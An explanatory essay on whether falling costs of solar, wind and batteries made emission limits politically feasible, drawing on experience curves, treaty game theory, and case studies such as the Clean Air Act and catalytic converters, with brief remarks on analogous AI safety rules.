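# How cheap clean technology made emission limits politically possible, and whether cheap safety tools could do the same for AI rules

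## Emission limits, clean-technology costs and the question of which comes first

Governments cut pollution mainly by restricting products that pollute or by helping cleaner ones grow. Since about 2000 many have done both, while the prices of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries have fallen sharply. According to a popular account, governments restrict a harmful product once there is a cheap substitute that does not cause the harm, so innovation and restriction reinforce each other. If that is right, it matters beyond energy. In artificial intelligence, for example, the cheap product would be a tool that marks machine-made content or tests a system for danger, and the restriction would be a law requiring its use.

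The account is plausible, and it is hard to test, because policy also helped to make the substitutes cheap.

### Limits and support

An emission limit is a rule that forbids, caps, phases out or taxes a polluting product or activity. For example, the European Union's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, caps the carbon dioxide that power stations and heavy industry may release. Each firm must hand in one allowance for every tonne it emits.

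Technology support is public money or a guaranteed market that helps a clean technology grow. From 2000 Germany supported solar power with a feed-in tariff, a law that obliged grid companies to buy solar electricity at a fixed price for twenty years, with electricity customers covering the extra cost. The guarantee mattered as much as the price, because a bank will lend cheaply against a fixed income. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), the annual cost survey of the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), cites an estimate that well-designed long-term contracts can cut the cost of a project's electricity by 30 to 40 percent through better financing alone.

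Emission caps and feed-in tariffs both narrow the cost gap, which is how much more the substitute costs than the polluting product, per unit or per tonne of emissions avoided. A cap makes coal power more expensive, and a feed-in tariff pays to bring down the price of solar. A cap immediately raises costs for the owners of coal plants, while a tariff spreads its cost over millions of customers, few of whom will notice the charge on their bills.

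Two policies are complements when each makes the other more effective or easier to adopt, and rivals when they crowd each other out. The same two policies can be either. A feed-in tariff that makes solar power cheap also makes an emissions cap cheaper to meet, and a government that knows this may choose a tighter cap. But if the cap is already fixed, every new solar farm frees allowances that a coal plant elsewhere can buy, and total emissions stay at the cap.

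A measure is politically feasible if a government can adopt it and keep it in force, given who gains, who loses and who can block it. A law that the next parliament repeals was feasible only for a while. A measure with large net benefits for the public can still fail if the few people who lose by it can veto it. Cost affects feasibility indirectly, by changing how many people lose and how much they lose.

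### The experience curve

The main reason to think that policy can lower a technology's cost is a regularity that the engineer Theodore Wright noticed in aeroplane manufacture in 1936. Each time the total number of units ever produced doubles, the cost of a unit tends to fall by a roughly constant percentage. This is the experience curve, or Wright's law:

cost = starting cost × (total production ÷ starting production)^(−b)

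The exponent *b* measures how steeply cost falls. When production doubles, the ratio in the brackets is 2, so the new cost is 2^(−b) times the old one. The learning rate is the fraction by which cost falls with each doubling, 1 − 2^(−b). *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), which applies portfolio theory to technologies of this kind, uses the same definitions with a different letter for the exponent. It also adds a random shock in each period, because actual costs vary around the trend.

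Solar panels make a good worked example. *Study addresses the connection between technology development and emissions-reduction policies* (Stauffer, 2016) describes an analysis by Jessika Trancik and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between 2000 and 2014 the world's solar capacity grew 126-fold, and the price of finished solar panels fell by 86 percent per kilowatt. Seven doublings make 128, so 126-fold growth is almost exactly seven doublings. To end at 14 percent of its starting level, the price had to fall by a little over 24 percent with each doubling. A panel that cost 100 at the start would cost about 75.5 after one doubling, 57 after two and 14 after seven. The learning rate is therefore a little over 24 percent, and *b* is about 0.41.

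The same calculation for wind gives a much smaller fall in cost. Capacity grew 23-fold, or about four and a half doublings, while the cost of wind electricity fell 35 percent, or about 9 percent per doubling.

This calculation uses installed capacity in place of total production. Wright's law concerns everything an industry has ever made, whereas Stauffer's figure counts only installed panels. The substitution is common, and the solar model in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) also uses global capacity to measure experience. It does little harm because most panels are eventually installed, though production also includes unsold stock.

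Price is a less reliable stand-in for cost. Dardour and colleagues report that module prices fell by roughly two-thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese manufacturers had built far more factories than the market needed. In the price war that followed, some sold panels near or below the cost of making them, so fitting a curve to prices from those years will overstate how much of the fall came from learning.

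Learning rates also vary with the period and with what is measured. For solar modules over some 35 years, *Charge Carrier Dynamics of Methylammonium Lead-Iodide Perovskite Solar Cells* (2016) puts the rate at about 20 percent. For the full installed cost of a solar plant, IRENA estimates 34 percent worldwide, ranging from 15 percent in Brazil to 49 percent in Europe. Europe's own capacity grew comparatively slowly while it bought panels that had become cheap through production elsewhere, mostly in China, so its high rate is surely not evidence that Europeans learn faster. According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), even the round 20 percent in the early literature is almost surely a result of sample bias.

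A deeper difficulty is that the curve records only a correlation. Total production doubled seven times in fourteen years at a fairly steady pace, so a price that fell 13 percent every year for reasons unconnected with production would have traced the same line. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* compares a model in which the cost of solar modules depends on total production with one in which it depends on the calendar. The production model has only slightly narrower forecast ranges, with a noise term of 0.145 against 0.153. The data barely separate the two models, but the difference matters for policy, because a government can make a technology cheaper by buying a lot of it early if production drives cost, but might as well wait if time does.

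The argument that production lowers costs rests on knowing what happens inside the factories. Trancik's group concluded that public research money played a role, but that policies that enlarged the market were a key contributor. A bigger market drew in competing firms, whose researchers improved the designs and whose technicians learned to waste less of the expensive silicon, and larger output brought economies of scale. No one coordinated this. Japan led solar installation before Germany took over, while the lead in wind passed from the United States to Germany and then to China. This is good evidence that demand mattered, but it does not show how much of the 86 percent would have come anyway.

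### The cost record to 2026

The usual measure of what electricity costs is the levelised cost, which is the lifetime cost of building, financing and running a plant divided by the electricity it will generate, with later years discounted. IRENA's 2026 survey has the newest official figures for new plants. Kothari's *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time* reports a later figure for batteries, from the December 2026 price survey by the research firm BloombergNEF.

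| Technology | What the figure measures | Latest value | Change since 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | Levelised cost, 2025 | $44 per megawatt-hour | −89% |
| Onshore wind | Levelised cost, 2025 | $33 per megawatt-hour | −71% |
| Offshore wind | Levelised cost, 2025 | $78 per megawatt-hour | −63% |
| Four-hour grid batteries | Installed cost, 2025 | $140 per kilowatt-hour | −95% |
| Battery packs, all uses | Average price, 2026 | $117 per kilowatt-hour | −92% |

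More than 90 percent of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. This was partly because a shortage of gas turbines roughly doubled the capital cost of a new gas plant, which would have widened the cost gap even if renewable technology had not improved.

China, which built close to two-thirds of the world's new solar capacity in 2025, heavily influences the global average costs. Without China, the average is $55 per megawatt-hour for solar and $51 for onshore wind. In the United States, new solar power averaged $62, compared with about $53 for new gas, so a politician there may reasonably doubt that solar is the cheapest power available.

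The long fall in costs has also slowed. Solar's levelised cost did not change in 2025, because more expensive finance and slightly lower output offset a 6 percent drop in installation cost. BloombergNEF's *Battery Storage Costs Hit Record Lows* (2026) reports that its benchmark costs for solar, onshore wind and offshore wind all rose that year. Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement, since IRENA averages the projects that opened and so gives China its full weight. Some slowing follows from the experience curve. The world had about 2,390 gigawatts of solar capacity at the end of 2025 and was adding some 510 a year, so at that pace the next doubling will take more than four years, up from two. IRENA expects the installed cost of a solar plant to fall from $667 per kilowatt in 2025 to $407 in 2030 and $351 in 2035.

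The 95 percent fall for grid batteries starts from a 2010 value that IRENA took from an experience-curve model, as it did for every year up to 2015, so that series can't be used to prove that batteries follow an experience curve. For battery packs, McKerracher's *New Record Lows for Battery Prices* shows the average surveyed price falling from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025. In *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Prices Fall to $108 Per Kilowatt-Hour* (2025), BloombergNEF forecast a further fall in 2026, but prices rose 5 percent, the second annual increase since the survey began. (The base for that percentage is $111, the 2025 figure in EconoTimes' *Lithium-Ion Battery Pack Costs Rise 5% to $117 per Kilowatt-Hour in 2026* (2026), presumably the old $108 in newer dollars.) Kothari attributes the rise to soaring demand for grid storage, along with tariffs and other trade disruptions.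 Policy can also raise the cost of clean technology. In North America, where tariffs and more local production pushed up prices, the average pack cost $145, against $88 in China.

### What a levelised cost leaves out

A levelised cost covers only the plant itself and does not reflect when the electricity arrives. Solar farms in one region all produce at midday, which pushes the market price down, sometimes below zero, and grid operators may order some of them to switch off. A customer who wants power at eight in the evening needs storage or another plant. IRENA therefore also calculates a "firm" cost, which includes enough batteries and spare panels to deliver power around the clock with 95 percent reliability. At good sites this came to between $54 and $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. These batteries shift power by hours, so they cannot store summer electricity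 for northern winters, when people need heating.

The measure also leaves out the costs of illness from coal smoke and damage from carbon dioxide. In 2014, on the MIT group's figures, solar power could compete with coal only after the group added the health costs of air pollution. A single number doesn't reflect the risk of a jump in fuel prices either, like the one that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz in early 2026.

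Most comparisons also set the cost of one new plant against another, which is the right test for a country deciding what to build next. The test is harder for a limit that closes existing coal plants. Their owners have already paid to build them, so the substitute must cost less than running them. IRENA cites an analysis in which new wind farms with batteries now pass this harder test in several large economies, including China, Germany and the United Kingdom.

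### Why the order of events does not settle the cause

Trancik and her colleagues described climate policy and technology as a mutually reinforcing cycle. Pledges to cut emissions require countries to build solar and wind plants, building them lowers the cost, and the lower cost makes stronger pledges affordable. In 2015 the group estimated that the pledges for that year's Paris climate agreement implied about 858 gigawatts of solar capacity by 2030, and that the same money could buy 1,210 gigawatts if costs fell as it forecast. The world passed both figures years early, which is as consistent with a Chinese industrial boom that owed little to any country's pledge as it is with the cycle.

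An imaginary country subsidises solar power in 2000, sees panel prices collapse by 2014 and bans new coal plants in 2016. The cheap panels may have made the ban possible. But the subsidy may also have created thousands of solar firms and installers who then lobbied for the ban, whatever panels cost. Investors may have expected the ban and put money into solar early, in which case the ban caused the price fall that came before it. Or rising public worry about the climate may have produced both the subsidy and the ban. All of these explanations fit the same dates, so choosing between them means asking what would have happened otherwise, for example by looking at countries that could buy the same cheap panels but passed no ban. Statistical studies face the same problem, because prices and policies can each affect the other in their data.

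Some people hold that governments impose serious emission limits only after a cheap substitute exists. Others argue that the limit, or a credible threat of one, makes firms develop the substitute. Advocates of policy sequencing, which means adopting easier measures first because they remove the obstacles to stricter ones, hold that government support comes before both, lowering costs and building up industries that later favour limits. Sceptics reply that the fate of a limit depends on the power of those who lose by it, not on how cheap the substitute is.

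## The view that limits wait for cheap substitutes

The best-known version of the view that cheap substitutes come first is the "iron law" of climate policy, which the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. set out in his 2010 book *The Climate Fix*. He argued that when a policy for economic growth conflicts with a policy for cutting emissions, growth "will win out every time". His later essay *The Iron Law of Climate Policy* gives the example of Steven Chu, who said in 2008 that American petrol ought to cost $9 or $10 a gallon. In 2012, as energy secretary, Chu told the Senate that he no longer thought so and wanted the price to fall.

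Pielke's evidence is mostly about voters. *Understanding the 'Iron Law' of Climate Policy* (Pielke 2026) reports a poll of more than 3,000 registered American voters that he and a colleague ran shortly before the 2024 election. It asked whether they would accept a monthly charge on their electricity bills to fight climate change. At $1, 47 percent accepted and 43 percent refused. At $20, support fell to 26 percent, and at $100, opponents outnumbered supporters seven to one. The question presents climate policy in its least attractive form, since few real limits arrive as a labelled fee. The $1 result is also hard to square with the iron law, because if a dollar a month cannot win a majority, something besides cost is putting people off.

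Read literally, the law is false, because carbon prices exist. The World Bank had counted more than 70 schemes by the time of Pielke's first essay. He replies that they appear in richer places, in places whose energy is already fairly clean, and where governments keep the price modest. This defense weakens the law, because if any price that survives counts as modest, no evidence could refute it. More usefully, he describes the law as a "boundary condition", meaning that voters will accept only so much extra cost and a policy must not exceed that amount. On this view, a government that wants stricter limits must make them cheaper to meet.

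### The Hartwell Paper

Prins, Galiana and colleagues (2010), in *The Hartwell Paper*, turned this idea into a programme. The fourteen co-authors, Pielke among them, met at an English country house two months after the Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 had ended in confusion. They concluded that the world would make little progress in moving away from fossil fuels until low-carbon energy was reliably cheaper. (Japan's steel and car makers' associations helped to pay for the project, which is worth knowing about a paper that opposes strict emission caps, though it does not make the argument wrong.)

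The paper rejects the two usual ways to speed up the shift to clean energy. It argues that subsidies would become harder to defend as they succeeded. Wind then supplied 2 percent of American electricity, and the paper estimates that a rise to 20 percent would push the annual subsidy to $20 billion. A high carbon price would also fail, it argues, because firms cannot easily patent basic research and would rather move abroad or trade permits than pay for it. American energy firms spent 0.23 percent on research, compared with 20 percent in pharmaceuticals. The paper therefore proposes a low, slowly rising carbon tax, with the revenue reserved for energy research. The rate would depend on what voters would accept, not on economists' estimates of the damage done by a tonne of carbon dioxide.

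Two of the co-authors, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger, came from the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank in California. According to the institute's summary, *Hartwell Paper*, the innovation is meant to "make clean energy cheap", a phrase that fairly describes the whole position. Some mainstream economists also hold this view. In *Climate Change, Climate Policy, and Economic Growth*, Stock (2019) argues that because carbon pricing is politically limited, economists should look for policies that drive low-carbon innovation. The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt makes a similar case about AI, with cheap safety tools in place of cheap energy.

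Clean energy became much cheaper after 2010, partly because of the subsidised demand that Prins and colleagues expected voters to tire of. Their paper was therefore better on the importance of cost than on how to reduce it.

### How a smaller cost gap changes the politics

Suppose a household uses 10 megawatt-hours of electricity a year. If clean electricity costs $24 more per megawatt-hour, the household pays an extra $20 a month, the level at which Pielke's poll found 26 percent support. If clean electricity costs $1.20 more per megawatt-hour, the household pays an extra $1 a month.

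Companies also respond to the cost gap. A manufacturer that can sell the substitute loses less from a ban and may even profit from it. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* uses this to explain why the chemical company DuPont backed international controls on its own product, though the order of events is contested. Firms that use energy worry about foreign competition. Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) describes "trade leakage", in which carbon-intensive industry shifts to countries that don't cut emissions when others do. This fear was part of why the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that capped rich countries' emissions. A steelworks has little reason to move when the clean process costs only slightly more.

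Lower costs may also change what governments want from a negotiation. Schmidt and Sewerin (2017), in *Technology as a driver of climate and energy politics*, contrast Kyoto with the Paris Agreement of 2015. At Kyoto, cutting emissions looked like a burden, and each negotiator tried to take on as little of it as possible. By the time of Paris, cheaper renewables and electric cars offered the prospect of new industries and jobs, which gave governments a reason to be ambitious. Schmidt and Sewerin call technology a decisive factor in the success at Paris.

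Their case is suggestive at best. The Paris Agreement also let each country choose its own target, which would have attracted more signatures even if solar panels had cost what they did in 1997. Schmidt and Sewerin wrote that research had yet to establish the causal links or test them quantitatively. They also credit national policies with much of the fall in costs, so they partly agree with those who think that support comes first.

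### Montreal and Kyoto

The most detailed comparison of this kind is the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007). The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and spray-can propellants that destroy the ozone layer. The US Senate approved it unanimously but opposed the Kyoto Protocol by 95 votes to none. Sunstein argues that American officials judged each treaty by its costs and benefits to the United States alone.

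President Reagan's economic advisers found that the value of preventing future skin-cancer deaths far outweighed the cost of the Montreal treaty's controls, even on industry's own estimates. The United States would have gained from making the cuts even if no other country had joined. The same reasoning explains why many countries cut CFCs earlier and further than the treaty required. Influential studies of the Kyoto treaty suggested that the United States would lose on balance even if every party complied. Sunstein predicted that the United States would ratify a climate treaty only if the perceived costs fell or the perceived benefits rose.

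Only half of that prediction concerns cheap substitutes. Ozone loss threatened Americans with a disease they could easily picture, while much of the benefit of Kyoto would have gone to other countries and later generations. Either a cheap substitute or a more frightening harm might have rescued Kyoto. In a reply, Magraw (2008), then president of the Center for International Environmental Law, objected that Sunstein had underestimated how much broader the activities behind climate change are than those behind ozone loss, and how many more measures they would require. This objection weakens the cost argument less than it seems to, because that breadth is a large part of why cutting greenhouse gases looked expensive.

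### Barrett's treaty arithmetic

The economist Scott Barrett has worked out when self-interested countries will join a treaty. In the simplest version, from *Climate Treaties and Backstop Technologies* (Barrett 2010), every tonne of emissions costs the same amount, *c*, to cut, and each country gains a benefit *b* from every tonne cut anywhere. No country acts alone if *c* is greater than *b*, but all *N* countries gain from acting together if *c* is less than *b* × *N*.

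Suppose ten countries can each cut one tonne of emissions, and each country gains $3 from every tonne cut. If cutting costs $20 a tonne, a country acting alone would pay $20 for a $3 benefit, so it does nothing. If all ten cut, each pays $20 and gains $30.

However, a ten-member treaty will not form. With seven members, each pays $20 and receives $21. If one left, the remaining six would receive only $18 for their $20, so they would stop cutting and the leaver would lose its $1 profit. This gives each of the seven a reason to stay. An eighth country has no reason to join, because it gets $21 for nothing outside the treaty, while inside it would get $24 and pay $20. In general, the number of members is *c* ÷ *b*, rounded up.

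| Cost per tonne | Countries that cut | Gain to each that cuts | Gain to each that does not | Total gain | Total if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29 | 10 | $1 | – | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | 7 | $1 | $21 | $70 | $100 |
| $10 | 4 | $2 | $12 | $80 | $200 |
| $4 | 2 | $2 | $6 | $52 | $260 |
| $2 | 10, with no treaty | $28 | – | $280 | $280 |

When cutting costs $2, every country cuts on its own, because its own $3 benefit exceeds the cost. On Sunstein's account, the United States was in this position with the Montreal Protocol, while the Kyoto Protocol would have cost it more, relative to its benefit, than any case in the table.

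In the rows in between, falling costs do not make agreement steadily easier. As the cost falls from $29 to $4, the treaty shrinks from ten members to two. When cuts are cheaper, fewer countries are needed to make them worthwhile, so each country can be more confident that the others will carry on without it. Likewise, in Barrett's own simulations with 100 countries, membership drops from 80 to 20 when the cost falls from 79.5 times a country's benefit to 19.5 times. The fear of free-riding goes away only when the cost falls below what each country gains from its own cuts.

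Barrett acknowledges that the model is crude. If each further tonne costs more to cut than the last, which is more realistic for ordinary emission cuts, a treaty keeps only three members however many countries there are. With 100 countries and his basic numbers, the treaty raises total cuts from 100 to 106, while full cooperation would deliver 10,000. He does not take the figure of three literally. Under weaker assumptions every country may join, but then each promises very little.

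Side benefits can move a country down the table. If cutting a tonne of emissions costs a country $7 but gives it cleaner air worth $5, the net cost is $2. Local jobs lower the net cost in the same way. This is probably the best way to understand Schmidt and Sewerin's point about opportunity, and it supports the popular account better than the price of solar panels alone would.

### Easiest to agree when least needed

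In the bottom row, all countries cut emissions voluntarily at $2, so a treaty that obliges them to do so would be easy to sign but would change nothing. Barrett (2009) makes this point in *The Coming Global Climate–Technology Revolution* about Google's plan at the time to produce renewable energy more cheaply than coal. If such plans succeeded, he wrote, the market would solve much of the problem without government intervention, let alone a treaty.

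This conclusion is too strong for national laws. The model treats a country as one decision-maker, but the company that pays $2 for a cleaner process doesn't collect the $3 benefit, which is spread over the whole population. It won't switch until a tax or a rule makes it. A national limit is redundant only when the substitute costs the company nothing extra. When the extra cost is between zero and $3, a limit is useful and fairly easy to pass, and the view that limits follow cheap substitutes is most convincing.

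A limit that comes after the substitute has become cheaper can still have an effect, for example by reaching firms that have been slow to switch. Even if the substitute is cheaper on average, some firms have unusual sites, old equipment or a product to defend. Sunstein notes that Britain, home to one of the largest CFC producers, resisted controls that the United States had already found cheap.

A limit also speeds up the switch to clean technology. Suppose a machine lasts twenty years, equal numbers of every age are in use, and from today every buyer chooses the clean model. The old machines will still emit ten years' worth of pollution at today's rate before the last one wears out. Banning their use after year ten cuts that by a quarter, to seven and a half years' worth, but owners will object to scrapping machines that still work.

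A law also makes it harder to return to the old product if fossil fuels become cheap again or a government less interested in cutting emissions takes office. How much harder depends on the country's political institutions. Schmidt and Sewerin observe that Germany's feed-in tariff lasted partly because reform needed majorities in both chambers of parliament, while American tax credits for wind rose and fell with budget fights in Congress.

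### Breakthrough technologies

If treaties on emissions fail, countries might instead agree to develop and adopt a new technology. Barrett examined this in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies* (2006) and concluded that it generally would not help. Each country still has to pay to adopt the technology once it exists, and if adopting it costs a country more than that country gains, the table above applies again with "adopt" in place of "cut". The exception is a technology with increasing returns, which is worth more to each user the more others use it, as a shared standard is. Once enough countries have adopted such a technology, the rest gain more by adopting it than by free-riding.

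Hoel and de Zeeuw's *Can a Focus on Breakthrough Technologies Improve the Performance of International Environmental Agreements?* (2009) objects that Barrett fixed the cost of adoption in advance, when research can lower it. If the ten countries in the earlier example spend enough on research to bring that cost down to $3, all ten will adopt without a treaty. Each then receives $30 and pays $3 to adopt, so it would be willing to contribute up to $27 to the research. As long as the research costs less than $270, equal contributions are stable, because a country that holds back its share leaves the project short and loses the whole benefit.

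This result is the closest the theory comes to proving that making clean energy cheap is a better approach than capping emissions. But spending nothing is also a stable outcome, since no country gains by being the only one to pay. The model also assumes that everyone knows how much research is enough. Barrett himself concluded in 2009 that breakthroughs would need public research money, a carbon price to reward private inventors, and cooperation between governments. That brings back the politically difficult carbon price, at a higher level than The Hartwell Paper expected voters to accept.

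### What to expect if the view is right

If this view is right, binding limits should come after the cost gap has narrowed, and earlier limits should be weak, full of exemptions or set for a distant year. Promises are a poor test because they are easy to make. In a 2010 article from the University of Colorado Boulder, Pielke described the emission targets of the day as "aspirational", comparable to a goal of ending world poverty. After a 1988 conference, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each pledged to cut emissions 20 percent by 2005, but Barrett records that none of them did. For treaties, Barrett's arithmetic implies a long period in which falling costs achieve little, followed by a sudden change.

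On this view, strict limits should appear first in countries that are rich, already have cleaner energy, or have no large fossil-fuel industry to protect. Countries that never subsidised solar power but can import cheap panels are a particularly good test. If cost is the deciding factor, they should tighten their rules about as readily as the countries that paid for the early panels. If they lag well behind, the domestic industry that subsidies created is the more likely cause of strict limits.

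Comparing industries within one country is a clearer test, because the government and the voters are the same. If limits wait for cheap substitutes, a country would restrict coal power well before steel, cement or aviation. Its rules for those three industries would be mild or come with public money while their clean options remain expensive.

On this view, governments relax limits when energy bills jump or the substitute becomes more expensive, and keep them when it stays cheap. Pielke holds that voters care more about the direction of change in energy spending than about its level. Americans spent about 3.8 percent of national income on energy in 2024, compared with more than 12 percent in the early 1980s, yet he thinks a rise to 5 percent would have political consequences. If a government repealed a limit while the substitute was cheaper than the polluting product and bills had not jumped,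 that would be strong evidence that something other than price determines whether limits last.

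## The view that limits bring the substitutes into being

A cleaner product often has no market until a government restricts the dirty one, because the buyer pays the extra cost while everyone shares the cleaner air. According to Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile*, Phil Myers, president of the Society for Automotive Engineers, wrote in 1970 that drivers would not choose to spend more on a cleaner car, so government had to shape the market. If he was right, a government that waits for a cheap substitute may wait a long time, because no firm has a reason to develop one.

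Technology forcing means setting a limit that existing technology cannot meet, so that firms must develop something that can. It is a bold use of a broader idea, induced innovation. That idea goes back to 1932, when the economist John Hicks argued that prices affect what people invent as well as what they buy. Later economists extended his argument to rules.

### A firm's bet on a limit

Suppose research on a substitute costs $50 million. The substitute will sell only if the government limits the old product, and will then earn $200 million. A firm that puts the chance of a limit at 20 percent expects to earn $40 million and doesn't invest, while a firm that puts it at 40 percent expects $80 million and does. The break-even point is 25 percent.

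Since the firm acts on what it expects, the research may begin, and even finish, before any law passes.

The less likely the research is to work, the more likely the limit must be to justify the investment. If the research has an even chance of working, the firm needs a limit to be more likely than not. If the chance is one in four, the firm only breaks even when the limit is certain. At 10 percent interest, delaying the limit by five years cuts the value of the $200 million to about $124 million, so even if the research is sure to work, the limit must be 40 percent likely for the firm to break even. Competition can also remove the incentive. If four firms each develop a substitute and share the sales equally, each earns $50 million and none makes a profit.

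A firm that already sells the old product has mixed interests. If it would earn $300 million from that product without a limit but only $200 million from the substitute under one, the limit leaves it $100 million worse off even with the substitute ready. It may therefore prepare for the limit while lobbying against it. An outside supplier that sells only the substitute earns $200 million under the limit and nothing without it.

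### The Clean Air Act and the catalytic converter

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 is probably the most famous technology-forcing law in American history, according to the think tank Equitable Growth (2016). It is known mainly for equipping ordinary cars with catalytic converters, which turn exhaust pollutants into harmless gases.

The engineer Eugene Houdry had built a rudimentary converter in the 1950s, before the act. In *Case Study of the Innovation Process*, a history of the converter written for the US Department of Transportation, Dexter (1979) reports that in 1957 the carmakers' own researchers judged converters the most promising option, though the lead in petrol ruined them.

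California then tried tying its limit to the availability of a substitute. A 1963 law required exhaust controls on new cars one year after the state certified that practical devices were available at reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers said they could fit nothing before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices, three of them converters from outside suppliers. By August the carmakers had found that they could equip the 1966 models, using retuned engines and air pumps of their own. The episode suggests that a rule tied to availability depends heavily on who reports what is available. The legal scholar Ann Carlson writes in Resilience's *How California's war on smog and its ambitious car pollution rules made everyone's air cleaner* (2026) that the federal government accused the carmakers of conspiring for years to keep emission controls off the market, in a case that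 ended in a settlement.

In the 1970 act, Congress demanded emission cuts of about 90 percent by 1975, knowing that the technology was not ready. Lee Iacocca, Ford's president, warned that the company could not keep producing cars after 1 January 1975. The figures below are in grams per mile. Most come from Dexter, and EPOnline's *Converting the masses* (1999) is the source for the nitrogen oxide limit eventually taking effect.

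| Pollutant | Limit on 1970 models | Limit in the 1970 act | Actual limit on 1975 models | When the act's limit applied nationwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 4.1 | 0.41, for 1975 | 1.5 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 34 | 3.4, for 1975 | 15 | Early 1980s |
| Nitrogen oxides | None | 0.40, for 1976 | 3.1 | Between 1986 and 1999 |

The act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to grant a one-year delay to firms that had tried in good faith to meet the limits and failed. Five companies applied, including General Motors (GM), Ford, Chrysler and Volvo. Engelhard, a precious-metals firm developing converters with Ford, publicly contradicted Ford by saying that one of its converters had stayed within the limits for 25,000 miles. Later in 1972 it claimed the full 50,000 that the law required. Ford objected that the test cars had run on special fuel and oil that drivers could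 not buy. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the delay, but an appeals court ordered him to hear the companies again. In April 1973 he granted it, with interim limits strict enough to push carmakers towards converters for most cars, and stricter limits for California.

Ford and Chrysler then asked Congress to freeze the limits, but other carmakers had already undermined their case. The EPA had certified a new Honda engine that met the original 1975 limits without a converter. GM, which by one estimate had spent $215 million on converters, testified that the converters were ready and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price.

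Congress kept the interim limits, and in the 1975 model year all of GM's cars and at least 70 percent of Ford's and Chrysler's had converters. Lead would have ruined the converters, so the EPA also required new cars that had them to use unleaded petrol. *Policy Evolution Under the Clean Air Act* dates the American phase-down of leaded petrol from this requirement. The deadline for the full 90 percent cut was postponed again in 1974, 1975 and 1977.

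The limit therefore moved an existing invention into mass production. There is a stronger case that it caused the next one, the "three-way" converter. The 1975 converters did not reduce nitrogen oxides. A three-way converter removes all three pollutants, but only if the engine keeps its mix of air and fuel very close to 14.5 to 1, which requires an oxygen sensor and electronic controls. Dexter dates serious work on it to the early 1970s, when firms saw that they would need it to meet the new limits. In early 1975 a GM vice president called it only "a theoretical possibility". In June 1976 California published tests of Volvos that emitted 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, less than half the limit that American carmakers were fighting as impossible to meet.

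Congress was considering whether to drop that limit. It settled on 1 gram, and Dexter thinks it quite possible that the rules would have been much weaker if foreign carmakers had not shown that the technology worked. The limit had prompted the development of the three-way converter, which then helped a weaker version of the limit survive. The tighter nitrogen oxide limits also had a drawback, because Chrysler had been developing an engine that burned fuel cleanly without a converter, and the engine could not meet those limits on its own. Dexter leaves open whether the converter's success crowded out something better.

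### California's electric cars

In 1990 California's air regulator tried a more ambitious version, requiring zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of large carmakers' new sales in the state in 1998, rising to 10 percent in 2003. In practice this meant battery cars, and the batteries of the time were heavy, expensive and quick to run down. In 1996, after an expert panel reported that better batteries would not be ready, the regulator dropped the quotas for the years before 2003, and it later loosened the 2003 quota too. Even in 2010, a 60-kilowatt-hour pack would have cost about $88,000 at the average price in BloombergNEF's survey.

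The mandate did have some effect. *Induced innovation in energy technologies and systems* (Grubb, Drummond and colleagues, 2021), a review of more than 200 papers, cites a study which found that the mandate's strictness was a significant factor in carmakers' patents and prototypes. But a prototype is far from a car that people will buy, and the lithium-ion battery that later made electric cars practical first reached the market in consumer electronics.

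### Why inventors stay with the dirty product

In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (2012), Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues modelled why clean technology may never catch up without help. In their model, scientists choose whether to improve a clean input, such as solar power, or a dirty one, such as coal power. They choose the one where an improvement would earn more, and each scientist builds on earlier work in the same field.

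If the dirty input sells $900 million a year and the clean one $100 million, an invention that earns 1 percent of sales is worth $9 million on the dirty side and $1 million on the clean side. Almost all scientists therefore work on the dirty input, and its lead grows. A carbon tax and research subsidies can reverse this. If the two inputs are close substitutes, both policies can be temporary, because scientists will keep working on the clean input once it has the bigger market. Delay is costly because the dirty input keeps improving, so the policies must last longer once they start.

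Car patents fit the model fairly well. Grubb and colleagues cite a study of 80 countries in which a 10 percent rise in fuel prices was associated with nearly 10 percent more patents on clean vehicles, and firms that had invented clean technology before were much more likely to do so again.

The model only partly supports the view that limits come first. A limit can replace the tax, but the best policy in the model also uses research subsidies, which puts it closer to The Hartwell Paper than most advocates of strict limits would like. Without the subsidies, a tax high enough to redirect science would do more economic damage.

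### The Porter hypothesis

In 1995 the business scholar Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde made the stronger claim, now known as the Porter hypothesis, that well-designed environmental rules prompt innovations that can repay part or all of the cost of complying. The weak version is only that rules stimulate innovation, while the strong version is that the firms end up more competitive.

Anyone who defends the strong version has to explain why firms would ignore profitable improvements until a regulator intervened. GM's fuel-saving converters are a weak example, because the saving was relative to cars that met the earlier limits through engine adjustments that wasted fuel. The rules had therefore caused at least part of the waste that the converter removed. Grubb and colleagues note that two major reviews report evidence for the hypothesis, though mostly about better business practices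 rather than new technology. They also describe a study of oil and gas rules in the Gulf of Mexico, which found that productivity improved if the researchers counted cleaner operations as output, but not if they counted only what the companies could sell.

### What the studies found

In most of the studies that Grubb and colleagues reviewed, stronger demand for clean technology, whether from energy prices, carbon prices or targeted policies, led to more patents. Costs fell as deployment grew for almost every technology, and the reviewers think deployment was the main cause. They also conclude that innovation builds on itself, so a field with a head start tends to keep it.

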